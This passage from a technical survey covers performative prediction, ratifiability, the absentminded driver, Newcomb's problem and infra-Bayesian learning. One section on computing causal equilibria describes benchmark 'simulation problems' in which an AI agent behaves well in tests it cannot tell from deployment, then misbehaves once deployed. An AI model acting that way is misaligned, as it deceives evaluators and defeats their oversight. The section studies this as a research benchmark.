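A model M is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss on its own data (that is, if M minimizes L(M given M)). If we replace utility with loss and reverse the inequality, the definition of a ratifiable act becomes that of a stable model. The model corresponds to the act and the data to the state. The definitions match even if the bank doesn't reason about its own choices as the man in Damascus does.

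*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) explicitly connects ratifiability to performative stability for a forecaster whose report influences the event. If the forecaster follows causal decision theory and regards its report as evidence about the event but not as a cause of it, its only ratifiable reports are the performatively stable ones. With a scoring rule that uniquely rewards accuracy, these are exactly the reports that are accurate once made.

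We can compare the two kinds of model by adapting an example from Perdomo and colleagues. Half the bank's applicants have a warning sign on their record. A model with parameter θ assigns these applicants a default probability of 0.5 + θ and the rest a default probability of 0.5 − θ. The true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. The loss is the squared error.

| Model | Predicted default rate with the sign | True rate | Average loss |
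|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

If the bank starts at θ = 0, retraining moves θ to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, towards the stable model. The optimal model is optimal only on the chosen measure, the loss. It has a lower loss than the stable model because its exaggerated predictions push the two groups further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. The stable model seems preferable, at least to anyone who wants honest predictions.

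### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues' condition for convergence uses three quantities. *Sensitivity* is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. *Smoothness* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. *Strong convexity* is the least curvature that the loss has around its lowest point. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

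sensitivity < convexity ÷ smoothness

Let ρ be sensitivity × smoothness ÷ convexity, so that the condition is ρ < 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ. If ρ is one-half, seven rounds reduce the distance by more than 99%.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to reach a stable model however low the sensitivity is. Suppose that a model is a number θ between −1 and 1, that using it produces data *y* = 0.01θ, and that a new model θ′ has loss *y* × θ′ on these data. The model θ = 0 is stable. But if the bank starts with any positive θ, the best model for the resulting data is −1. The best model for the data that −1 produces is 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever.

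Another example from Perdomo and colleagues has no stable model. The model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one-half and 0 otherwise. Whatever the model predicts, a different prediction would have been better, as in Death in Damascus. Retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1.

Where plain retraining fails, more sophisticated methods may not find a stable model quickly either. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem for which computer scientists don't expect a fast algorithm. This is true even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model. Stable models still exist in these problems,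 but finding one may take an impractical amount of computation when the model has many parameters.

Convergence also says little about how good the stable model is. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, if the loss is strongly convex, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most

2 × sensitivity × (the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data) ÷ convexity

The two are therefore close if the model barely influences the data, but if it has more influence, the bound can be too loose to help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the only stable model can be the worst model, even when ρ is below 1 and retraining is sure to reach it.

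In one problem of this kind, a model is again a number θ between −1 and 1, and using it produces data *z* = 0.8θ. The loss of a new model θ′ on these data is 1 + θ′² ÷ 2 − *z* × θ′. The best model for the current data is θ′ = *z*, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.8.

| Times retrained | θ | Loss on the data it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
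| 5 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

Each new model looks like an improvement before the company uses it. On the data that the first model produced, the second has a loss of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the first. But once the company uses the second model, the data change and its loss rises to 0.81. The process ends at the model with the highest loss, and the data at that point don't reveal the problem, because no other model would do better on them.

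### Mixtures of models and policies

If no stable model exists, a mixture of models may still be approximately stable. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) recounts Farina and Perdomo's 2026 proof that any learner with vanishing external regret produces such a mixture, however the data depend on the model. The mixture gives equal weight to each model the learner has used. It is approximately stable in the sense that no single model would have a much lower average loss on the data that these models produced.

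In the example without a stable model, suppose the predictor alternates between 0.49 and 0.5. The outcome is 1 after the first prediction and 0 after the second, so the average squared error is about 0.255. Always predicting 0.5 would have had an error of 0.25 on the same outcomes, so switching to it appears to reduce the error by only 0.005. This standard is weaker than ratifiability, because it doesn't require each model in the mixture to be best for its own data. When the predictor says 0.49, for example, the outcome is 1, so predicting 1 would have had no error.

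Researchers have also extended the earlier work on retraining policies in reinforcement learning. In 2025, Sahitaj and colleagues studied stable policies for several agents learning at once, and Pollatos and colleagues allowed for corrupted data. Basu and colleagues, like Chen and Huang, sought the optimal policy rather than a stable one.

Mixtures let us drop the matching assumption for prediction. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that they also let us drop the assumption that the environment isn't too sensitive to the policy, but only for local stability, not global stability. A mixture is *locally stable* if no change of actions looks better when we weight each situation by how often the current policies reach it. Mandal gives a learning rule whose mixture approaches local stability in any environment, even a discontinuous one, with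 a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. A mixture is *globally stable* if no single policy would earn more on average in the environments that the mixture produces, and some environments have no globally stable mixture.

The counterexample is a chain of stages that the agent must survive to earn anything. Suppose there are ten stages with two actions at each. In environment A, the first action is safe and the second has a 20% chance of ending the run. In environment B, the reverse is true. The agent faces whichever environment its policy is less likely to survive.

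Suppose the agent alternates between two policies that choose almost evenly at every stage, one slightly favouring the first action and the other slightly favouring the second. It then faces A and B equally often, and survives about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its runs. Changing its action at a single stage gains almost nothing, since either action is safe half the time, so the mixture is very close to locally stable. But it isn't globally stable, because always taking the first action would survive every run in A and 11% of runs in B, an average of about 55%.

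The 55% assumes that the environments stay as they were. If the agent always took the first action, it would face B every time and survive only 11% of its runs. Mandal proves that for every mixture in this problem, some alternative of this kind looks better by at least a fixed amount. A learner can get close to global stability if its policy has only a small effect on which situations follow which. How close it is guaranteed to get depends on the size of that effect, and the guarantee needs no limit on how the rewards respond.

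## Imperfect memory: a setting where the best policy is ratifiable

A learner that compares single actions can't keep to the best policy in Newcomb's problem, because that policy isn't ratifiable. The best policy is ratifiable, however, when a policy affects the outcome only through what the agent herself does at moments she can't tell apart because she forgets. Game theorists call this kind of forgetting *imperfect recall*. The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997).

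A driver sits in a bar, planning her way home. The first exit on the highway leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. The second exit leads home and is worth 4. If she passes both exits, she will spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. She knows that when she reaches an exit, she won't be able to tell which one it is or remember whether she has already passed one.

She therefore can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second. Always exiting gets her 0 and always continuing gets her 1. If she instead continues with probability *p* at each exit, she gets home with probability *p* × (1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so

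value of the policy = 4*p* × (1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

Tossing a coin at each exit has an expected value of 1.25. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which has an expected value of 4/3. Randomising helps only because she can face the same choice twice on one trip. If an agent never faces the same choice twice, some pure policy is at least as good as any mixture.

### Reconsidering at the exit

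Suppose the driver can't randomise and has planned always to continue. When she reaches an exit, it is equally likely to be either one, so exiting is worth 2 on average and continuing is worth 1. If she has instead planned always to exit, she knows she is at the first exit. By the causal rule she should then continue once and take the next exit, as *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains. As in Death in Damascus, neither pure policy is ratifiable.

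The best random policy is. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability *p*, so we can give the two exits weights of 1 and *p*. Suppose that she considers changing what she does at this exit only, and would follow her policy at the other. Exiting is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second. Continuing is worth 4 × (1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p* at the first and 1 at the second. The totals are

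exit: 1 × 0 + *p* × 4 = 4*p*

continue: 1 × (4 − 3*p*) + *p* × 1 = 4 − 2*p*

Continuing and exiting score equally at *p* = 2/3. Continuing scores higher below that value and exiting scores higher above it, so the best policy is the only ratifiable one.

Dividing the scores by the total weight, 1 + *p*, gives the expected payoffs. At *p* = 2/3, both are 8/5. This is more than the 4/3 she expected in the bar because the weights count a trip twice if it reaches both exits, and only those trips have a nonzero payoff.

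### Causal equilibria

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues study the general version of this test in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). A policy is a *causal equilibrium* if, in every kind of situation it reaches, each action it takes is at least as good as any alternative. When comparing actions, the agent assumes she deviates only this once and weights the places she might be by how often the policy reaches them. This is Bell and colleagues' strong ratifiability with added uncertainty about where the agent is.

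Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every policy that is best in advance passes this test. The driver's scores show why. Continuing scores (4 − 2*p*) − 4*p* = 4 − 6*p* more than exiting, which is also the slope of the policy's value, 4*p* − 3*p*². If she raises *p* by a tiny amount ε, she switches from exiting to continuing with probability ε at each exit she reaches. She switches at both with probability of only about ε², which is negligible, so the policy's value changes by about ε times the total effect of switching at one exit at a time. If another action scored higher than one the policy takes, moving a little probability to it would improve the policy, so the policy wouldn't have been the best.

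The argument fails in Newcomb's problem because a small change in the policy also changes the prediction, and evaluating a single deviation by the player omits that effect.

Games between several forgetful players may have no Nash equilibrium, but *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) shows that they always have an equilibrium based on the one-deviation test. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) applies the driver's problem to someone who responds to a series of offers without knowing how long the bargaining has lasted.

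A causal equilibrium need not be the best policy. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a highway with three exits. Home is at the third exit and is worth 10, the first two exits are worth 0, and driving past all three is worth 1. The best policy continues at each exit with probability 20/27, or about 74%, and is worth about 1.83. But always exiting, which is worth 0, is also a causal equilibrium, because a driver who continued just once would take the second exit, which is worth 0 too. She would have to continue at least twice to gain anything.

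An evidential version of the test rules out always exiting. In this version, the driver takes her current choice as evidence of what she does at every exit she can't distinguish from this one, so she compares whole policies for the highway. A policy is an *evidential equilibrium* if there is no kind of situation where changing the policy for all situations of that kind looks better. Every policy that is best in advance is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal equilibrium.

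An inferior policy can also pass the evidential test, because the test changes the policy for only one kind of situation at a time. Suppose an agent turns left or right, forgets which, and then makes a second turn at a place that looks different from the first. The payoff is 2 for two right turns, 1 for two left turns, and 0 otherwise. Turning left twice passes both tests, since changing either turn alone would lower the payoff to 0.

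### Where the driver thinks she is

The weights of 1 and *p* give the driver a 3/5 probability of being at the first exit when she follows the best policy. If she made the trip many times, three-fifths of the exits she reached would be first exits. She could instead split each trip's probability equally between the exits on it. One-third of trips end at the first exit and two-thirds reach both, so she would assign probability 2/3 to being at the first exit. Continuing would then be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the best policy would no longer be ratifiable.

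The evidential rule needs these trip-based beliefs. Every trip reaches an exit, so reaching one doesn't change the probabilities of the trips, and each policy is worth the same as it was in the bar. If the driver uses visit-based beliefs with the evidential rule, she counts the longer trips twice and picks a worse policy.

| Rule | Beliefs based on | Chance of continuing in equilibrium | Value in advance |
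|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Visits | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Causal | Trips | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| Evidential | Visits | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| Evidential | Trips | 0.667 | 1.333 |

The Sleeping Beauty problem in philosophy raises the same disagreement about beliefs. Experimenters toss a fair coin to decide whether to wake a sleeper once or twice, and she can't remember any earlier waking. *Halfers* think that when she wakes, she should assign probability 1/2 to being woken only once, and *thirders* think she should assign it 1/3.

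Piccione and Rubinstein show how a halfer can lose money. At every waking, a bettor offers the sleeper $1.10 if this is the only waking, in return for $1 if it isn't. Each bet looks favourable to a halfer, who thinks the two cases are equally likely. But if she always accepts, she gains $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half. A causal agent with the halfer's beliefs accepts, because she evaluates each bet separately. An evidential agent with the same beliefs declines, because accepting now means she accepts both times if there are two wakings.

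Piccione and Rubinstein don't regard the one-deviation test as a complete solution. If the driver assumes that she will also use her new odds at any later exit, but bases her beliefs about where she is on how often her old policy reaches each exit, the only policy she won't want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19. They find both assumptions about her later choices appealing, but don't think either is always valid.

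They also note that being at the second exit isn't a state in Savage's sense, because what the driver does at the first exit affects whether she gets there. This is a serious problem for anyone comparing whole policies at the exit. It matters less for the one-deviation test, because the driver's choice at an exit can't change which exit she is at.

### Computing causal equilibria

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues built a set of 61 test problems, with up to 23 million points in the decision tree, and compared several methods for solving them. The problems are of three kinds:

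- *Simulation problems*, in which a tester tries out an AI agent before deploying it, and the agent can't distinguish the tests from deployment.
- *Detection problems*, in which an agent searches for suitable people, such as blood donors, but must forget whom it has already found unsuitable. They resemble the game Battleship with no memory of misses.
- *Random problems*, with randomly generated trees and payoffs.

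A simple simulation problem has the same structure as the highway with three exits. An agent that behaves well in two tests is then deployed and gets 10 for behaving badly or 1 for behaving well. If it fails a test, it gets 0. Its best policy is to behave well about 74% of the time, whereas without the tests it would always misbehave. Under this policy, it reaches deployment in about 55% of runs and misbehaves there in about 14% of all runs.

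The best policy is hard to compute in general. It is NP-complete even to tell whether some policy reaches a target value or every policy falls short of it by a fixed margin, so computer scientists don't expect a fast method that always works. The researchers therefore looked mainly for causal equilibria. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that most improves its value, can find approximate equilibria reasonably fast, but very precise ones are probably hard to find too.

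They compared Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the best policy, with three kinds of gradient descent and four kinds of regret matching, Hart and Mas-Colell's learning procedure for games. Most runs had a limit of four hours.

| Method | Problems solved to the required precision | Problems with the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
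| AMSGrad, an adaptive gradient method | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching, four versions | 79–90% | 70–74% |

Regret matching was usually much faster than ordinary gradient descent. On the largest random problem, the original version of regret matching took 23 minutes and gradient descent took over three and a half hours. AMSGrad took only 13 minutes, but it had an advantage because 27 settings were tried on each problem and the best was reported, while regret matching needs no such tuning.

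The equilibria were often as good as the best known policy, but not always. On a random problem with 24,000 points, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.72 before running out of time, while the other methods reached equilibria worth between 0.66 and 0.68.

The gap can be far larger in problems designed to cause it. In one family of such problems, a policy is a single probability *x* with value (*x*^*k* − ε)² ÷ ε. If *k* is 100 and ε is 0.01, the best policy is *x* = 1, which has a value of about 98. But from any starting point below about 0.955, gradient descent and regret matching both end at *x* = 0, which has a value of 0.01, because the value rises as *x* falls in that range.

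### Could the player be the prediction?

The participant in Neal's version of Newcomb insurance could be either the real person or the predictor's simulation. Cooper and colleagues ask whether causal decision theorists could take this view of predictors in general, and so find the best policy ratifiable.

In the original problem with a perfect predictor, suppose the player thinks each possibility is 50% likely and wants the real person to do well either way. If the player is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put in the $1,000,000. If the player is real, it forgoes $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

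0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

whatever policy the player follows, and always taking one box is the only ratifiable policy. The calculation works as it does for the driver, because the player's policy now takes effect at two moments that the player can't tell apart.

Which choice seems better also depends on how likely the player thinks they are to be the simulation. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random on heads and simulates the player on tails, which makes it 75% accurate. The player could then be in any of three equally common positions: the real player after heads, the real player after tails or the simulation. A thirder gives the simulation a probability of 1/3, and a halfer gives it 1/4. If the prize in the opaque box is $2,500 instead of $1,000,000, always taking one box earns $1,875 on average and always taking both earns $1,625. The thirder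 agrees that taking one box is better, by about $167, but the halfer thinks taking both is better by $125.

Other predictions depend on the policy in more complicated ways. In Cooper and colleagues' main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first choice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she thinks Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

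This is exactly what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea before each choice, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore think it 6/7 likely that she is one of the six simulations. Three policies are then ratifiable:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Value of the policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
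| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available to her. The second is the worst, but it passes because the slope of the value is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

Cooper and colleagues prove that a finite number of simulations can reproduce a prediction exactly when the formula linking it to the policy is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients. The best policy is then always ratifiable. For any continuous formula, they can use increasingly close approximations, and some of the ratifiable policies of these approximations approach the best policy. If the formula also has a slope everywhere, the agent can use beliefs that match only how the prediction responds to small changes in the policy, and the best policy is again ratifiable.

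Two-boxers can object that a predictor might study the player's genes and never simulate anyone, in which case a player who expects to be a simulation is mistaken. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a player might identify with anything that behaves exactly as the player does. But in their general method, they choose the agent's beliefs to fit how the prediction responds to the policy. So even though the best policy is ratifiable under those beliefs, this is not independent evidence that a causal decision theorist should take one box.

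The method can't handle every predictor. In the poisoned wine case, the best policy is never to drink, and an agent with that policy knows the wine is safe. If she is the real agent, drinking looks better, and if she is part of the prediction, her choice makes no difference because the real agent won't drink. Cooper and colleagues prove that abstaining isn't ratifiable under any beliefs about which situation she is in, as long as she gives some probability to being the real agent and none to situations that can't arise.

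The simulation and the real agent must also be able to randomise independently. In a version of the Adversarial Offer, the seller simulates the buyer and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if it takes neither. Each box costs $1. If the simulation and the buyer always make the same choice, the buyer never gets the $3, so the best policy is to buy nothing. But a buyer with that policy thinks each box is 50% likely to hold $3, so either one looks worth buying.

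## Learning that scores whole policies instead of actions

In Newcomb's problem, a learner can keep to the best policy if it compares whole policies instead of single actions.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. A Q-learner keeps a running value for each action. Suppose another learner instead keeps a value for each of five policies, which take only the opaque box with probability 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It follows each policy for a long stretch and records the average reward. The average rises from 5 to 10 as that probability rises from 0 to 1, so the learner settles on always taking only the opaque box.

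Under any of the mixed policies, this learner still earns 5 more in the rounds where it takes both boxes. That difference pushes a Q-learner towards two-boxing, but it doesn't affect the policy learner, which combines all its rewards into one average. Policy regret also measures success by letting the environment respond to each alternative.

The long stretches are essential. Suppose the learner instead picked "always one" or "always both" by tossing a coin every morning, and the predictor knew only the odds. The opaque box would be full half the time under either policy. "Always one" would average 5 and "always both" would average 10, so the learner would end up taking both boxes.

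### Doing what has worked

The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the *law of effect*, which says roughly that an animal repeats responses that led to satisfaction and drops those that led to discomfort. Oesterheld applies this law to a series of Newcomb-like problems to argue that learning can lead to evidential decision theory. The agent repeats whatever actions were followed by high rewards in similar problems. Oesterheld calls the proof trivial, but many people find the result surprising. The rule also avoids untestable claims about what a player who took one box would have received by taking both.

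Here the agent uses the law of effect to score single actions, which is enough when the predictor forecasts the action itself. When the predictor knows only the probability of each action, the agent has to score whole policies to get the same result. In both cases, the agent does well if it scores what the predictor responds to.

Evolution can also favour one-boxing without any individual learning. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) randomly matches predictors with players of two types. One type takes its own predictability into account and takes one box, while the other ignores it and takes both. The predictors can see a player's type, and evolution favours the one-boxers. For example, suppose the predictors are always right and each type multiplies in proportion to its winnings. One-boxers who start as 1% of the population would make up 91% after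 one generation. If the predictors couldn't see the types, two-boxers would win $1,000 more on average and would spread instead.

Scoring actions and scoring policies can lead to different choices even when the predictor is perfect. In the XOR blackmail problem, a house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can predict whether the owner would pay him. He sends a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or the owner will pay on receiving the letter. Suppose the owner faces this situation every year.

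| Policy | Years with a letter | Cost in a year with a letter | Average cost over all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

An owner who looks only at years with a letter learns to pay, because paying has always gone with a house free of termites. If the owner instead compares the policies over all years, they learn to refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) similarly distinguishes evidential agents that condition on their next action from those that condition on their entire policy.

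### Hypotheses that bid for control

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer develop the law of effect into a standard of rationality for agents with limited computing power. In each round, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get, between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define rewards for options that the agent didn't take. A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option in each problem and promises a reward for it. The agent must meet two conditions:

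- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short, in total, of what it promised.

An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in every round:

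1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less.
2. The agent does what the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. The allowances shrink over time, but the total that each hypothesis receives grows without limit.

Suppose the agent always faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and we scale the rewards so that $1,001,000 counts as 1. One hypothesis recommends taking both boxes and promises a reward of 1. Another recommends taking one box and promises 0.9. Each starts with a wealth of 1. The first hypothesis wins the first auction, pays 1 and gets back about 0.001. It can now bid almost nothing, so the second wins, pays 0.9 and receives 0.999. The second gets richer every time it wins, while the first has to save up its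 allowance until it can bid more than 0.9. If its allowance in round *n* is 1/*n*, a win around round 1,000 would be followed by wins around rounds 2,460 and 6,000. The agent never stops testing two-boxing, but the share of rounds in which it takes one box approaches 100%.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that if some option gives a reward of at least L whenever the agent takes it, and the agent can easily identify the option and calculate L, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least L. One of the hypotheses recommends that option with a promised reward of exactly L. The actual reward never falls below L, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimates are at least L, and by the first condition its average reward must be too. A similar result holds for options with random rewards.

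The guarantee depends on the reward an option gives when the agent takes it, whereas ratifiability also depends on the rewards the other options would have given. The two can conflict. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. Neither option is ratifiable, because whichever one the agent chooses, the other would have given more. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take A almost every time and gets 0.5.

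In another example, the agent takes the first of two actions with probability *p*, and both actions give a reward of 0.25 + 0.5*p*. Because the rewards are always equal, every policy is ratifiable and no learner has any external or internal regret. But the reward rises from 0.25 if the agent never takes the first action to 0.75 if it always does. An agent that chooses without randomising gets 0.75 whenever it takes the first action, so by the guarantee it learns to take that action.

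The promises are needed because an agent may test different hypotheses on problems that offer different rewards. Suppose it can choose any number from a list and receives that number as its reward. One policy picks the highest number, and another picks the lowest number above one-half if there is one. If the agent tests the first policy on the list 0.2, 0.4 and the second on 0.6, 0.9, the second looks better because it earns 0.6 and the first earns only 0.4. With promises, the first policy can promise 0.4 for one list and 0.9 for the other, and the agent will find that it earns both. Choosing at random which policy to test would also remove the bias, but the three authors don't want rationality to depend on having a random device.

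A hypothesis covers every problem, but the auction scores it one round at a time. In the repeated Newcomb problem where the host fills the box according to yesterday's choice, this leads the agent to take both boxes almost every day, for about $1,000 a day. One hypothesis always recommends both boxes and promises exactly what they will pay that day, which it can calculate from yesterday's choice. Because its promises are always accurate, the agent must earn at least as much on average as both boxes pay each day, and the agent can do that only by taking both almost every day. The theory deliberately leaves out effects on later rounds, so it doesn't always lead to the best long-run policy.

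It also allows very different outcomes when two such agents meet. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, unlike learners with vanishing external regret, they can settle into cooperating almost always, even though each cares only about the current round. But they can also settle close to mutual defection.

### Where the world model comes from

Most arguments about Newcomb's problem stipulate that the predictor is reliable. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects to separating how an agent should decide from how it learned about its situation. On her view, a world model has a definite meaning only together with a method for learning models of that kind. An agent that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly will learn a model in which taking one box makes the money appear, because its experience supports that relationship even though the choice doesn't physically cause the money to be there.

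A Bayesian learner starts with a list of complete descriptions of the world and works out which is right. Its guarantees generally require the true description to be on the list. This is a problem when the world contains a predictor that simulates the agent, because the agent can't hold a full model of something at least as complex as itself.

A learner can do almost perfectly under every hypothesis it considers and still fail badly in a world that none of them describes. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which the agent assumes that each observation depends only on its latest action and chance. The agent takes the worse of two actions as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the better one when the pattern breaks. Under each of its hypotheses, the pattern will probably break soon, so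 the agent loses almost nothing by following this rule. But if the observations always alternate, it takes the worse action forever.

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows incomplete hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. For example, a hypothesis might include every distribution in which every fourth observation is 0, with no restriction on the other observations. The agent evaluates a policy by its result under the worst distribution in the set. It tries to learn a policy that does nearly as well as possible, by this standard, under whichever of its hypotheses are true.

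### Kosoy's decision rule

In 2025, Kosoy presented a decision rule based on this approach, which she now calls *Disambiguative Decision Theory*. It uses losses instead of rewards, with 0 as the best possible result. To evaluate a policy, the agent does the following:

1. For every policy it could have, it lists the histories that might result and their probabilities, taking into account how a predictor would respond to that policy.
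2. It removes every history that includes an action the policy under evaluation would not take. A removed history adds nothing to the loss.
3. It calculates the expected loss from the histories that remain in each list, and takes the highest.

The agent picks the policy that minimizes this worst case. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, suppose the loss is how far the player's winnings fall short of $1,001,000, in millions of dollars.

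| Policy evaluated | Full box, player takes one | Empty box, player takes both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.001 | Removed: 0 | 0.001 |
| Both boxes | Removed: 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rule therefore selects one-boxing. One-boxing fails the test for ratifiability because the player could have taken both boxes when the opaque one was full. This history isn't in either list because no policy leads to it. Under the rule, the owner in XOR blackmail also refuses, since the worst-case expected cost is $10,000 for refusing and $10,990 for paying.

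The rule can fail if the player can see into both boxes. Suppose a perfect predictor puts the million in the second box only if he foresees that the player would take just that box on seeing it full. For simplicity, assume that a player who sees the second box empty always takes both, so the only choice left is what to do on seeing it full. A player who would then take just the second box sees it full and gets $1,000,000, while a player who would take both sees it empty and gets $1,000.

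| Policy on seeing a full box | Full box, player takes one | Empty box, player takes both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Take both | Removed: 0 | 1 | 1 |

The worst cases are equal, so the rule permits either policy, although one earns $999,000 more. The tie comes from the second column. A player who would take one box when the box is full also takes both when it is empty, so the agent can't remove this history. If the box is always empty, the player never shows how they would have responded to a full one.

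Kosoy calls a problem *pseudocausal* if the results never depend on what the agent would do in situations with probability zero. The transparent version isn't pseudocausal. If the player's policy is to take both boxes, a full box has probability zero, yet whether the box is full depends on what the player would do on seeing it full.

A weaker condition, *stability*, is enough for her main theorem. A problem is stable if it has a best policy such that every worse policy sometimes leads to an action the best policy would not have taken in the same situation. She proves that in any stable problem with enough repetitions, the rule agrees with the policy that is best in advance.

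Repetition helps because an imitation eventually fails. Suppose the predictor fills the second box 1% of the time even for players who would take both. A full box now has a positive probability under either policy, so the problem is pseudocausal. If the player uses the same policy in every round, the worst-case average losses are as follows.

| Rounds | Take one on seeing a full box | Take both on seeing a full box |
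|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

In the worst case for a player who would take one box, the predictor treats them as someone who would take both. That can continue only while every box is empty, because a player's choice on seeing a full box shows which kind of player they are. The chance of 100 empty boxes in a row is about 37%. Kosoy thinks pseudocausality is a natural condition, since a real agent is never certain of the rules. If it saw something that should be impossible, it ought to conclude that it was facing a different problem.

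### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner in 2026. It handles problems with one situation and finitely many outcomes. They first checked that when its hypotheses contain no sets, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian learner on ordinary slot-machine problems.

In the next test, the agent knows only that the first of two machines pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round, and an opponent may be choosing them. The agent always plays the second machine, because its worst case is better. It loses at most 0.3 a round compared with playing the better machine, whereas always playing the first could lose it 0.5. A Bayesian agent would play the first machine under some priors, but Aryal and colleagues note that under a uniform prior it would also play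 the second.

A third test has a good machine that pays out 70% of the time and a poor one that pays out 30%. In risky worlds, the good machine also occasionally loses the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents below do, and they always play the machine that currently looks best.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
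|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 610 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Aryal and colleagues also tried Bayesian agents that explore by *Thompson sampling*: drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. Given the wrong prior, these agents did almost as badly, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%. Given the right prior, their 95th percentile was 125, slightly better than the infra-Bayesian agent's. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is therefore over Bayesian agents that are badly wrong about the risk. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about 100 times that of a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

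In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the agent found the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, switching from taking both boxes to taking one at 55%. But the researchers gave it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it could calculate the average reward of each candidate policy and pick the highest without learning anything. The test shows that an agent that evaluates whole policies can choose the best one, but not that it could discover the predictor from experience, which is what Kosoy's argument is about.

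### Traps, computation and pessimism

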